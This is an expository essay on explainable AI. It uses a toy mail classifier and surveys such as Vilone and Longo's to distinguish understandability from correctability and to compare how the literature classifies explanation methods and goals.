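# Understandability and correctability as aims of explainable AI, and how surveys classify explanation goals and methods

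## What it means to explain a machine-learning model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to show people what a machine-learning model does and why. Banks use such models to score credit, courts to predict who will reoffend while on bail, and doctors to help with diagnosis, often without anyone being able to explain how the model reached a given answer. Surveys of the field list dozens of properties that a good explanation should have. One is understandability, which means that people come to grasp the model. Another is correctability, which means that people can use the explanation to fix the model, and a method can provide either property without the other.

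### Models, features and weights

A machine-learning model is a program that a computer works out from examples, whereas a person writes an ordinary program instruction by instruction. Molnar, in *Terminology*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls the model's inputs features and its output a prediction. The examples make up the training data. When the prediction is a category, such as spam or not spam, the model is a classifier. In the simplest models each feature has a weight, a number that the training process sets, and the model adds up the weighted features. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the formula:

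y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a feature, each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant.

For *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a mail program that files messages under hockey or baseball. A toy version might have only four features, each a word. A feature's value is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in the message, including the sender's name, and 0 otherwise. Suppose training on a handful of messages has produced weights of +3 for "bob", +2 for "goalie", −1.5 for "pitcher" and −1 for "inning", with b equal to zero. The program adds b to the weights of the words present, then files the message under hockey if the total is above zero and under baseball otherwise.

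Bob is a colleague who happened to write most of the hockey messages in the training data. Today he writes that last night's pitcher was superb. The word "Bob" adds 3 to the score and "pitcher" subtracts 1.5, so the total is 1.5 and the classifier wrongly labels the message as hockey. The mistake comes from his name, which has nothing to do with either sport.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a real classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

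Anyone can reproduce a similar result with scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a worked example in the programming library's documentation. It trains a linear classifier on 2,034 messages from four discussion groups. The classifier's top word for atheism is "keith", ahead of "god" and "atheists". "Caltech" comes fifth because it appears in email addresses that people quoted in their replies. When the developers remove headers, signatures and quotations, both words drop out of the top five, and the earlier test scores turn out to have been too optimistic.

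Test accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of fault, because the test messages usually contain the same irrelevant clues as the training messages. Molnar's *Introduction* (2025) compares such models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. One of his examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

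### Why people call large models black boxes

A person can read a model with four weights, but a neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication. Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025) notes that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, more than any person could follow. "Black box" usually means a model like this, whose numbers can be inspected but don't help a person understand its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also uses the term for a model that its owner keeps secret. A model can fit one meaning without the other. A company could sell a secret model made of three simple rules, which would be clear to the company but opaque to the people it is used to judge. The owner of a large neural network can inspect every weight and still not know why it made a prediction.

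A model that seems readable in principle can also be too large to understand. scikit-learn's newsgroup classifier had 7,831 words as features. Weld and Bansal (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that in a similar word-based model, a person can still look up any one word and see from its weight which way and how strongly it pushes the prediction. But Ribeiro and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect anyone to comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected.

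### Five kinds of explanation

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one of its predictions, and returns information meant to explain it. Applied to Bob's message about the pitcher, the common kinds would produce quite different things:

- A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution: +3 for "bob" and −1.5 for "pitcher".
- A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original. Here it could be a short decision tree: if the message is from Bob, hockey; if not, but it mentions a goalie, hockey; otherwise baseball.
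- A rule gives conditions that settle the prediction whatever else the message contains. "Any message from Bob goes to hockey" is such a rule, because the two baseball words together come to only −2.5 and cannot outweigh his name.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Had somebody else sent the same message, it would have gone to baseball.
- An example-based explanation points to relevant cases, for instance the training messages that did most to produce the prediction. These would mostly be old hockey messages from Bob.

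All five explanations point to Bob, but they give different information. The rule leaves out how much "pitcher" counted, and the reader has to notice what the old messages have in common. The four words can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, and the decision tree gets one of them wrong. When someone other than Bob mentions a goalie, a pitcher and an inning, the classifier's total is −0.5, which means baseball, but the tree gives hockey.

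Rudin argues that if a surrogate disagrees with the original model a tenth of the time, nobody can trust the explanation, and so nobody can trust the model either. Her deeper objection is that a surrogate can match the model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model reached them. She describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the model never uses. Such a surrogate lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect what the model computes. In the email example, an unfaithful surrogate would be one that attributes the sorting to the street name in Bob's signature. It would predict the folder well enough, but deleting the street name would not change where any message goes.

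### Three distinctions between methods

Most descriptions of explanation methods rely on the same three distinctions. One is based on when the explanation is produced. An ante-hoc method builds a model that is "transparent by construction" (*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, 2025). The toy classifier is an example, since its weights are both the mechanism and the explanation. A post-hoc method is a separate procedure applied to a model after training.

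Explanation methods also differ in how much access they need to the model. Model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model, such as the activations inside a neural network. Model-agnostic methods only change the inputs and record how the outputs change, so they work on any model.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is both post-hoc and model-agnostic. Suppose a neural network now sorts the mail. LIME makes thousands of copies of Bob's message with random words deleted, runs each copy through the network and records the result. It then fits a small linear model to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and allowing only a limited number of words. If the copies that keep "bob" tend to go to hockey and the others to baseball, "bob" gets a large positive weight. Formally, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

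L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, πₓ measures closeness to the message x, L measures how badly g imitates f near that message, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The output is a feature attribution that comes from a surrogate model, so the five kinds above overlap. LIME can only find causes that its vocabulary can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can explain. In the same way, if the network used the hour at which Bob sent his message, deleting words would never reveal it.

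Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. For a message from Alice about a goalie, a correct local attribution would not mention Bob, because his name is not in the message. Somebody who checked only Alice's mail could read many accurate local explanations and never find the fault. The full list of weights is a global explanation and shows the fault immediately.

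*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats the three distinctions as independent. In practice, the categories overlap somewhat. Molnar shows that multiplying each feature of a linear model by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, an attribution that textbooks usually classify under post-hoc, model-agnostic methods.

Ante-hoc models come with faithful explanations, but the usual argument for using a complex model and explaining it post hoc is that it is more accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general law, and says that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. Weld and Bansal are less optimistic about simple models for text, sound and images, where there can be millions of features and deep networks do much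 better.

Email sorting gives Rudin some support. In scikit-learn's comparison of eight classifiers on the stripped newsgroup messages, the most accurate, at 77.9%, was a version of naive Bayes, a simple method that assigns each word its own weight. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, was the least accurate, at 70%. However, none of the eight was a neural network, and a reader of the naive Bayes model would still have to keep track of 5,316 words.

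### From expert systems to deep learning

The problem of explaining AI systems predates machine learning's current popularity. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes one of them, MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could answer questions about its advice and reasoning. Such answers mattered because, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers had found that physicians would ignore a system's advice unless it came with a rationale. Since people had written the rules, an explanation could cite the ones the program had used. Trained neural networks have no such rules to cite, so explaining them often came to mean building a simpler model to stand in for them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020)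 reviewed about 350 articles and found only sporadic work in the 1970s and 1980s, growing interest from the 1990s, and a recognised body of knowledge after 2010. They attributed the later surge mainly to machine learning, particularly deep learning. Molnar dates the surge to around 2015, with model-agnostic methods drawing much of the attention.

### Two people, one explanation

Suppose Alice wonders why Bob's message about the pitcher is in her hockey folder, and Carol, who maintains the classifier, wants it to stop using Bob's name. The counterfactual answers Alice's question in one sentence. It also shows Carol the problem but gives her no way to fix it. She could move the message to the baseball folder by hand, which adds a training example, but as Kulesza and colleagues observe of a similar case, she would then be hoping that the system learns from the topic and not the sender. If she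 can edit the weights, she can set the weight for "bob" to zero, which lowers the total to −1.5 and moves the message to baseball.

Carol's job is harder if a neural network does the sorting and all she has is a surrogate tree. Crossing out the branch about Bob changes the tree but not the network. Weld and Bansal would like such edits to carry back to the original model, but they doubt that anyone will find a general way to do this, because simplifying a complex model is not generally reversible.

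*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) suggests that global methods typically suit developers, while local methods better serve a system's operators and the people it affects. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not settle Carol's case, because the tree and the list of weights are both global and only the weights let her change anything. Carol can search the 7,831 weights for one name and set its weight to zero, but Alice might never work out from the same list why her message went to hockey. Someone choosing a method therefore needs a way to tell beforehand when an explanation that works for one of them will be useless to the other.

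## Defining the aim: what understandability and correctability mean

Alice wants to know why her mail ends up where it does, and Carol wants to change where it goes. Researchers call the first aim understandability and the second correctability, but they use the terms loosely, and some definitions differ greatly from the papers they cite. Anyone who picks a method because a survey credits it with either property should first check how the survey defines the term.

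### A table of notions

Vilone and Longo's review gathers definitions from many authors into a single table. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". The queries returned several thousand results, but they concluded that only the first ten pages could contain anything relevant. In those pages they found almost two hundred peer-reviewed publications. They then checked the reference lists of these publications, and of the articles they found there, until no new articles appeared. They excluded work without peer review, discussions of explanation in philosophy and psychology, and techniques that shed light on a model but were not designed to explain one.

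They sorted the roughly 350 resulting articles into reviews, studies of notions related to explainability, new methods, and evaluations of methods, with some articles in more than one group. Two journal articles followed in 2021. *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence* covers the notions and the evaluations, and *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* covers the methods.

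The search terms probably affected the review's coverage of correctability. Much of the research on letting people correct a model goes by other names. For example, Kulesza and colleagues chose "interactive machine learning" and "end user programming" as the keywords for their 2015 paper, so a search for terms containing "explainable" could easily miss work like theirs. The table cites a dozen papers for interpretability and only two for correctability, both from Kulesza's group.

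The table has about three dozen entries, each with a one-line definition and references. The entries describe different kinds of things. Soundness is a property of an explanation, monotonicity is a property of a model, and explicability concerns whether a robot does what people expect of it. The table defines understandability as "the capacity of a method of explainability to make a model understandable", and correctability as the capacity of such a method "to allow end-users make technical adjustments to an underlying model". The two definitions have different problems.

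### What it takes to understand a model

The definition of understandability is circular, so someone who doesn't already know what makes a model understandable could not use it to decide whether Alice understands her mail program. The definition of "mental fit", a much rarer term, is a little more informative because it refers to a person's ability to grasp and evaluate a model, although "grasp" is only another word for "understand".

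Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) criticized the field's definitions in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. They compared published definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, including Vilone and Longo's, and found that authors had defined each of the four terms at least once as how understandable a system is to humans.

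They illustrate their own proposal with a rescue robot working with a human partner. If the robot says that the team should search the kitchen, it has disclosed its decision, and the partner can interpret it. If it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it has clarified the decision, and the partner can understand it. Verhagen and colleagues call disclosure transparency and clarification explainability, and they use interpretability and understandability to describe what the human knows. The distinction is useful because a system can explain a great deal and still leave a person confused. But the definition is still circular, since it defines an understandable system as one that a human can understand.

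*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), another large survey, specifies what the person has to understand. It defines a model as understandable if a human can understand its function "without any need for explaining its internal structure" or the way it processes data. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes the same distinction. It uses the word understanding to mean a "functional" understanding, which describes the model's black-box behaviour, as opposed to a mechanistic understanding of its inner workings.

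The toy mail classifier has weights of +3 for "bob", +2 for "goalie", −1.5 for "pitcher" and −1 for "inning", and a simple rule describes its behaviour exactly for all sixteen combinations of these words. A message goes to hockey if Bob sent it, or if it mentions a goalie and does not mention both a pitcher and an inning. Otherwise it goes to baseball. Alice could learn this rule and predict every folder correctly without knowing about the weights. By Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, this functional understanding of the model would be complete.

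Carol could learn the same sentence and still not know how to repair the classifier. Suppose she lowers the weight of Bob's name from 3 to 2 to reduce its influence. Bob's message about the pitcher now scores 0.5, so it is still classified as hockey. The classification doesn't change until she lowers the weight to 1.5. If training had doubled every weight, the classifier would sort all sixteen combinations as before, but she would have to lower the weight of "bob" from 6 to 3. Two models with the same function can need different repairs, so Carol can't work out from a description of the function alone which number to change or by how much.

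*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) makes a related distinction between two types of mental model, the inner picture people use to predict how a system will behave. Someone with a functional mental model knows how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while someone with a structural one knows how and why it works. "Functional" here describes a weaker understanding than it does for Montavon. Alice could have a functional mental model in Kulesza's sense because she knows how to open her folders and move messages between them, without knowing what determines the sorting.

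Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also depart from their own definition of understandability, which concerns a model's function. A few lines later, they write that understandability measures how well a human can understand a decision made by a model. Understanding a decision is local, whereas understanding a model's function is global. Alice may fully understand why the model classified one message as hockey and still be unable to predict how it will classify the next.

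A better definition replaces "understand" with something an observer can check. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, a definition that *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) quotes among many vaguer ones. On this definition, we can test whether Alice understands her mail program by asking where a particular message would have gone if Carol had sent it, or if Bob had left out the word "pitcher", and checking whether she is right. Her answers also give some evidence of whether she knows why the model does what it does, because a person who only remembers that Bob's messages usually land in hockey has no basis for answering the question about Carol.

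It also matters whether Alice has understood the model or only the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) separates the two, and notes that people often generalise from an explanation of one prediction to the whole model. Suppose Alice reads that the message about the pitcher would have gone to baseball if somebody else had sent it. She may conclude that only Bob's mail goes to hockey. The explanation is true and she understood it, but she is wrong about the model, which sends anyone's message about a goalie to hockey unless the baseball words outweigh it. According to *Explanation Navigator*, interpreting an explanation correctly includes recognising what it leaves unspecified. A questionnaire that asks whether an explanation was clear would not detect Alice's mistake.

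### Lipton's three notions of transparency

Much of the later vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton argued that researchers used "interpretability" for several different ideas but wrote as though everyone agreed on one. He divided transparency, the opposite of being a black box, into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to a prediction. The toy classifier easily qualifies. Lipton noted that a large model may still require little work per prediction. In a decision tree, for example, the number of branches may grow much faster than the length of the path that a single prediction follows. Word-based classifiers can also be large but require few calculations per prediction. The scikit-learn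 newsgroup model has 7,831 words, too many to hold in mind, but a fifty-word message needs only about fifty weights. A patient reader could check one prediction by hand without having an overall picture of the model.

Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a big enough one can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Researchers who want simulatability therefore have to enforce it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's three categories, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect the whole tree and calculate its output.

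Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For Carol, this notion matters most, because she only has to find one weight and know what it does. It fails if the features are anonymous or heavily processed, since she has no way to judge a weight on "feature 212". Lipton also warned that weights can look more meaningful than they are. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. So a weight that Carol reads correctly today may mean something else after she removes a different feature and retrains the model.

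Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to mean an understanding of the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on new data. They had no such guarantee for deep networks at the time. Understanding the training procedure matters for correction because people often correct a model by supplying new examples and training it again. The better they understand the procedure, the more confident they can be about how the new examples will change the model.

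The third term, algorithmic transparency, has since changed its meaning. Vilone and Longo's table defines it as the degree of confidence that a learning algorithm will behave "sensibly" in general, which is vague but recognisable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses it to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, which concerns prediction instead of training. Read literally, this definition would include any neural network with published weights, although Lipton used neural networks as his example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

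### Interpretability, intelligibility, comprehensibility and transparency

Lipton observed that some papers treat interpretability, understandability and intelligibility as the same thing. Others define each term separately, but their definitions differ, as the two large surveys show.

| Term | Vilone and Longo | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The capacity to bring out the meaning of an abstract concept | How far a model makes sense to an observer; elsewhere, the ability to explain meaning in understandable terms |
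| Intelligibility | The capacity to be grasped by the intellect alone | The same as understandability |
| Comprehensibility | The quality of the language that an explanation method uses | A learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that humans understand |
| Transparency | A method's capacity to explain how a system works, even when it behaves unexpectedly | The property of a model that is understandable by itself |

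Vilone and Longo treat transparency as a property of the explanation method, so a good post-hoc method could provide it for a neural network, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a property of the model, which no procedure applied afterwards could supply. A buyer who asks for a "transparent" system might therefore get either a model that is itself transparent or a neural network with a post-hoc explanation method.

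Vilone and Longo's comprehensibility is about wording, so a false explanation could score highly on it. Verhagen and colleagues pointed out that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of interpretability, one as a passive characteristic of the model and the other as an ability to explain. Clinciu and Hastie tried to settle the matter with a diagram in which transparency contains the other terms they studied (intelligibility, interpretability and explainability), and they advised against using the terms interchangeably. That advice is sensible, but readers can't assume that writers have followed it. It is safer to check whether each use of a term refers to the model, the explanation, or what a person knows after reading the explanation.

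### Where correctability comes from

Vilone and Longo cite two papers for correctability, both by Kulesza's group, from 2013 and 2015. The 2013 paper is about soundness (how truthful each part of an explanation is) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers). The 2015 paper introduced correctability as a design principle. It builds on *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), in which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues proposed that a learning system and its user should explain things to each other, but did not yet set out principles for doing so.

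In the 2015 version, correctability means that users can "explain corrections back to the learning system". The system explains its prediction, and the user corrects the system by editing that explanation. If the program shows Alice the words that made it file a message under hockey, she can remove "bob" from the list, and the program stops using that word.

Vilone and Longo reproduce the definition of soundness almost word for word, but they describe this exchange as "technical adjustments". That phrase omits the requirement that users correct the system through the explanation. It also suggests a task for an engineer, although Kulesza and colleagues were designing for people who know about their own mail but nothing about machine learning.

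The looser wording also covers adjustments that don't correct the fault. Suppose the mail program has a slider for the score a message must exceed to count as hockey, and Alice moves it from 0 to 1.5. Bob's message about the pitcher scores exactly 1.5, so it now goes to baseball, as it should. Alice has made a technical adjustment to the underlying model, but the program still relies on Bob's name and has become worse at recognising hockey. A message from Bob about an inning scores 2 and still goes to hockey, while a message from somebody else that mentions a goalie and an inning scores 1 and now goes to baseball.

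Kulesza's wording also has a gap, because a user could explain a correction to a system that then did not apply it. The 2015 paper covers this with a separate principle that the system must honour feedback. For comparing methods, it is simpler to include the result in the definition: an explanation provides correctability to the extent that it lets a person change the model so that a fault they have seen goes away. The fault here is the model's reliance on Bob's name, which correcting the result for one message does not remove.

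This version is less strict than Kulesza's in one respect, since it doesn't require the person to edit the explanation itself. Carol might read a counterfactual that identifies Bob's name as the cause, then open a separate file and set the name's weight to zero. She needs the file to make the correction, but without the explanation she wouldn't know which of its 7,831 weights to change. Whether an explanation provides correctability therefore depends partly on what else the person can access, and a claim that a method is "correctable" is incomplete unless it states who has access to what.

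### The meanings of "actionable"

In the 2015 paper, "Be Actionable" is one of the principles under correctability. An explanation is actionable if the user can adjust it directly. Kulesza and colleagues didn't want people to have to read an explanation in one part of the screen and then work out how to apply it in another, which they described as having to "transfer knowledge".

Vilone and Longo cite the same two papers for actionability and define it as the capacity of a learning algorithm "to transfer new knowledge to end-users". The phrase seems to come from Kulesza's sentence, but there the transfer of knowledge was a chore that an actionable explanation would remove. Vilone and Longo also make actionability a property of the learning algorithm rather than of the explanation. A printed sheet of facts that the program had discovered about Alice's mail would be actionable by their definition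 but clearly not by Kulesza's.

Other writers use "actionable" in other senses. The abstract of *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence* refers to "actionable information" that can inform decisions, which might mean a doctor choosing a treatment without any change to the model. In work on counterfactual explanations, an actionable change is usually one that the affected person could make. For example, borrowers can't change their age, but they can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which Lipton describes as a way of gaming credit scores. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to research whose insights guide actions outside interpretability research.

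These senses can conflict. The explanation "You would have got the loan with a lower debt ratio" is actionable for the applicant but useless to a developer who suspects that the model weighs debt ratios wrongly. Readers learn very little from a survey that records actionability without defining it.

### Undoing, refining, diagnosing and contesting

Several other aims sound like correctability. The closest is reversibility, which also comes from the 2015 paper and means that users can undo their own changes. People who edit a model sometimes make it worse, and being able to undo their edits limits the damage and encourages them to experiment. But undoing only returns the model to an earlier state. If Carol deletes "goalie" by mistake, she can restore it, but the restored model still has the original problem about Bob.

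In their table, Vilone and Longo define refinement as the capacity to guide experts in improving a model's performance or robustness. But correcting a fault can lower measured performance, as it did when scikit-learn's developers removed headers and signatures from the newsgroup messages. Someone who aimed for refinement and judged it by the test score might have restored the headers and signatures.

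The entry for "scrutability / diagnosis" covers inspecting a training process that fails to converge or performs badly. Inspection finds a problem but doesn't necessarily fix it, and it would miss the fault with Bob's name if training ran smoothly and the score was good. Vilone and Longo's sources for the entry include two surveys of recommender systems, a field in which scrutability means that users can tell the system it is wrong. This older sense is much closer to correctability than the one in the table.

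People contest a decision, not the model that made it. Discussing proposed European rules, Lipton argued that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it gives clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offers a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records wrongly show that the applicant missed a payment. She proves the error and the bank reverses the decision, though the model may have been working properly. A bank might also overturn a refusal caused by a fault in the model but leave the fault in place for the next applicant. Similarly, if the program doesn't learn when Alice drags a message out of the hockey folder, she has corrected one decision but not the model.

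### Four cases

If understandability means that a person can predict what the model will do, and correctability means that they can remove a fault, an explanation could provide both, either one alone, or neither. All four combinations occur, though examples of one are hard to find.

Kulesza's mail program was meant to be both understandable and correctable. It showed the words behind each prediction and let people change how much each word counted. In the 2015 study, users understood the program better and corrected it more efficiently.

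An explanation that people can read but not change helps them understand a system but doesn't let them correct it. In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight song recommendations each, with printed sheets explaining how the program had chosen them. The people who got the soundest and most complete sheets achieved three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender, though with so few participants this result is only suggestive. However well participants understood the recommender, they couldn't use the printed sheets to adjust it. *Editable XAI* (2026) objects to "static and read-only" explanations for the same reason, and offers a program that lets people rewrite the explanation.

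Users who cannot control a system may also understand it less, because they stop reading its explanations. The 2013 paper cites a study by Bunt and colleagues in which users with no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any type of explanation.

It is hard to find an explanation that lets people correct a model without understanding it. A program that learns only from the labels people give it is a correctable model, but not a correctable explanation, because it explains nothing. Alice can keep moving Bob's baseball messages to the right folder until the program stops misfiling them, without ever finding out what was wrong. Kulesza and colleagues might say that no explanation can be correctable without understanding, since they hold that people need some understanding of a system before they can debug it properly. They also report a linear correlation between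 the quality of people's mental models and their ability to control a recommender.

An example-based explanation could be an exception to this correlation, however. Suppose the program lists the old messages that contributed most to classifying Bob's latest message as hockey, with a button beside each that deletes it from the training data. Alice deletes a batch of old hockey messages because they look irrelevant, and the program retrains. The weight for "bob" shrinks and the fault goes away. Alice had to understand that those messages were to blame, but she may still not know that the program uses senders' names, in which case she would fail a test that asked where the message would have gone if Carol had sent it. She also can't tell what else she has changed. If those messages contained most of the uses of the word "goalie", the program may now be worse at recognising hockey.

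An explanation may look fine yet provide neither understandability nor correctability. The unfaithful surrogate that attributes the error to the street name in Bob's signature is short and easy to read, and Alice would probably say that she understands the program. But when Bob writes from his phone, without a signature, she expects the program to send his message to baseball, and it sends it to hockey. Removing street names from the training messages and retraining wouldn't help Carol fix the error either, because the classifier never relied on them.

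## Classifying the goals: how surveys sort what explanations are for

Alice wants to understand her mail program and Carol wants to correct it, but explanations can serve other goals too. A shop may want its customers to buy more, and a regulator may want to find out who is to blame for a mistake. Surveys sort these goals by different criteria, such as who receives the explanation, what effect it should have, or what users ask. The choice of criterion partly determines whether understanding and correcting appear in a survey's classification.

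### Explanations for designers and for end users

An early classification comes from research on expert systems. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, wrote that researchers had worked on explaining these programs for two reasons: to persuade end users to accept the programs' advice, and to help developers debug and maintain the programs' knowledge. The usual explanation was a trace, a record of the rules the program had applied. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought traces suited engineers doing maintenance far better than end users. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, also report that non-experts often struggled with traces, which in many cases helped only with debugging.

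Wick and Thompson proposed giving end users a reconstructive explanation, which takes some elements of the program's reasoning and works out a plausible connection between them, using other knowledge such as textbooks. Vilone and Longo describe Wick and Thompson's program REX, which explained high water pressure under a concrete dam. Its explanation went from cause to effect, though the expert system need not have reasoned in that order: soil erosion under the dam had broken the drainage pipes, so water drained more slowly and the pressure rose.

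Wick accepted this loss of faithfulness. He thought that if a system's strategy was too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute a more understandable one. The user might then understand the dam without understanding the program, and a textbook explanation could hide a faulty rule that a trace would have shown. But Wick also pointed out that trying to justify a learned rule might reveal exceptions that the learning system had missed. For example, a hockey handbook would contain no justification for filing a message under hockey because Bob sent it, and the lack of one would be a clue to Carol that the rule might be wrong.

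### Four reasons and seven aims

Adadi and Berrada's survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), sorts goals into four reasons for explaining: to justify decisions, to control a model by finding its flaws and debugging it, to improve its accuracy and efficiency, and to discover new knowledge. Vilone and Longo repeat this list.

Correcting a model falls under both control and improvement, which can conflict because removing a fault sometimes lowers the model's measured accuracy. Understanding the model has no heading of its own, but Vilone and Longo include making its functioning transparent in their description of control. Discovery concerns knowledge about the world. In the toy mail classifier, the weight of +3 for "bob" is a fault for Carol, but it could be a discovery for someone studying the office, since it reflects the fact that Bob wrote most of the hockey messages.

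Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, sort goals by their intended effect on the user. Recommender systems suggest things like films or products, and explanations of their suggestions can have seven aims:

- Transparency: show how the system works.
- Scrutability: give users a way to object when the system gets something wrong.
- Trust: make users more confident in the system.
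- Effectiveness: help people choose well.
- Persuasiveness: get people to try or buy something.
- Efficiency: speed up people's decisions.
- Satisfaction: make the system easier or more enjoyable to use.

Transparency is the goal closest to understandability, but it doesn't require that the user understands the system. Scrutability is the closest to correctability, but it doesn't require that the system changes.

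Tintarev and Masthoff also show that an explanation can be useful without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film even if the system picked it by comparing customers' tastes. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, call such a plausible reason a justification and point out that it may have no connection to the algorithm behind the recommendation. Justifications resemble Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations in this respect.

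*Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) gives a later list of primary goals for explanations in recommender systems, which replaces satisfaction with debugging. The list keeps scrutability, so it has one goal for users who object to what the system does and another for the people who repair it.

This literature makes it hard to tell how common each of these goals is. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies and, according to Balog and Radlinski, found that transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness. But their review covered only explanations for end users and excluded visualisations that help data scientists understand an algorithm's output, so it can't show how often explanations help developers with debugging.

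### Goals matched to people

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine goals: trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They also name the main audiences for each. They found that almost none of the papers they reviewed agreed completely on the goals. The most common was informativeness, which they assign to every audience. It is also the closest to understanding, since the purpose in most of the papers that pursue it is to extract information about a model's inner relations. Understanding the model is not one of the nine goals, but a diagram in the survey shows it and regulatory compliance as the two needs common to all audiences.

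Two of the nine goals are close to correcting a model. Accessibility means that end users can get more involved in improving and developing the model, and interactivity includes their ability to tweak it. The survey cites about thirty papers for accessibility and eight for interactivity. It doesn't list developers or data scientists as a main audience for either goal, so Alice's corrections fit this scheme more easily than Carol's.

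In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) collected 29 desiderata, or things that people want from AI systems, from more than 100 publications. They matched these to five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide where to use a system) and regulators. They assign "debugability", which means identifying and fixing errors, only to developers. They assign "controllability" to users, which means keeping human control over a system but doesn't specifically include repairing it. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* makes a similar division for large language models, where developers want to debug the models and end users want things like informed consent and fairness.

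There is little reason to treat this division as a fact about what people want. When a publication didn't say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a stakeholder themselves, mostly by common sense. Kulesza and colleagues had already shown that people without training in machine learning could correct a mail program. The evidence that explanations help developers is also thin. Of the 29 sources that Langer and colleagues cite for debugability, only three investigated the claim empirically.

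### What users ask

Lists drawn from the literature mostly record what researchers think explanations are for, while other classifications start with users' questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that sorts goals into "how", "why", "why-not", "what-if", "how-to" and "what-else" questions. Alice might ask why Bob's message about the pitcher went to the hockey folder, why it didn't go to the baseball folder, or what would have happened if Carol had sent it. "How-to" questions are probably the closest to correction, but Alice could ask how to get one message into the baseball folder without wanting to change the model.

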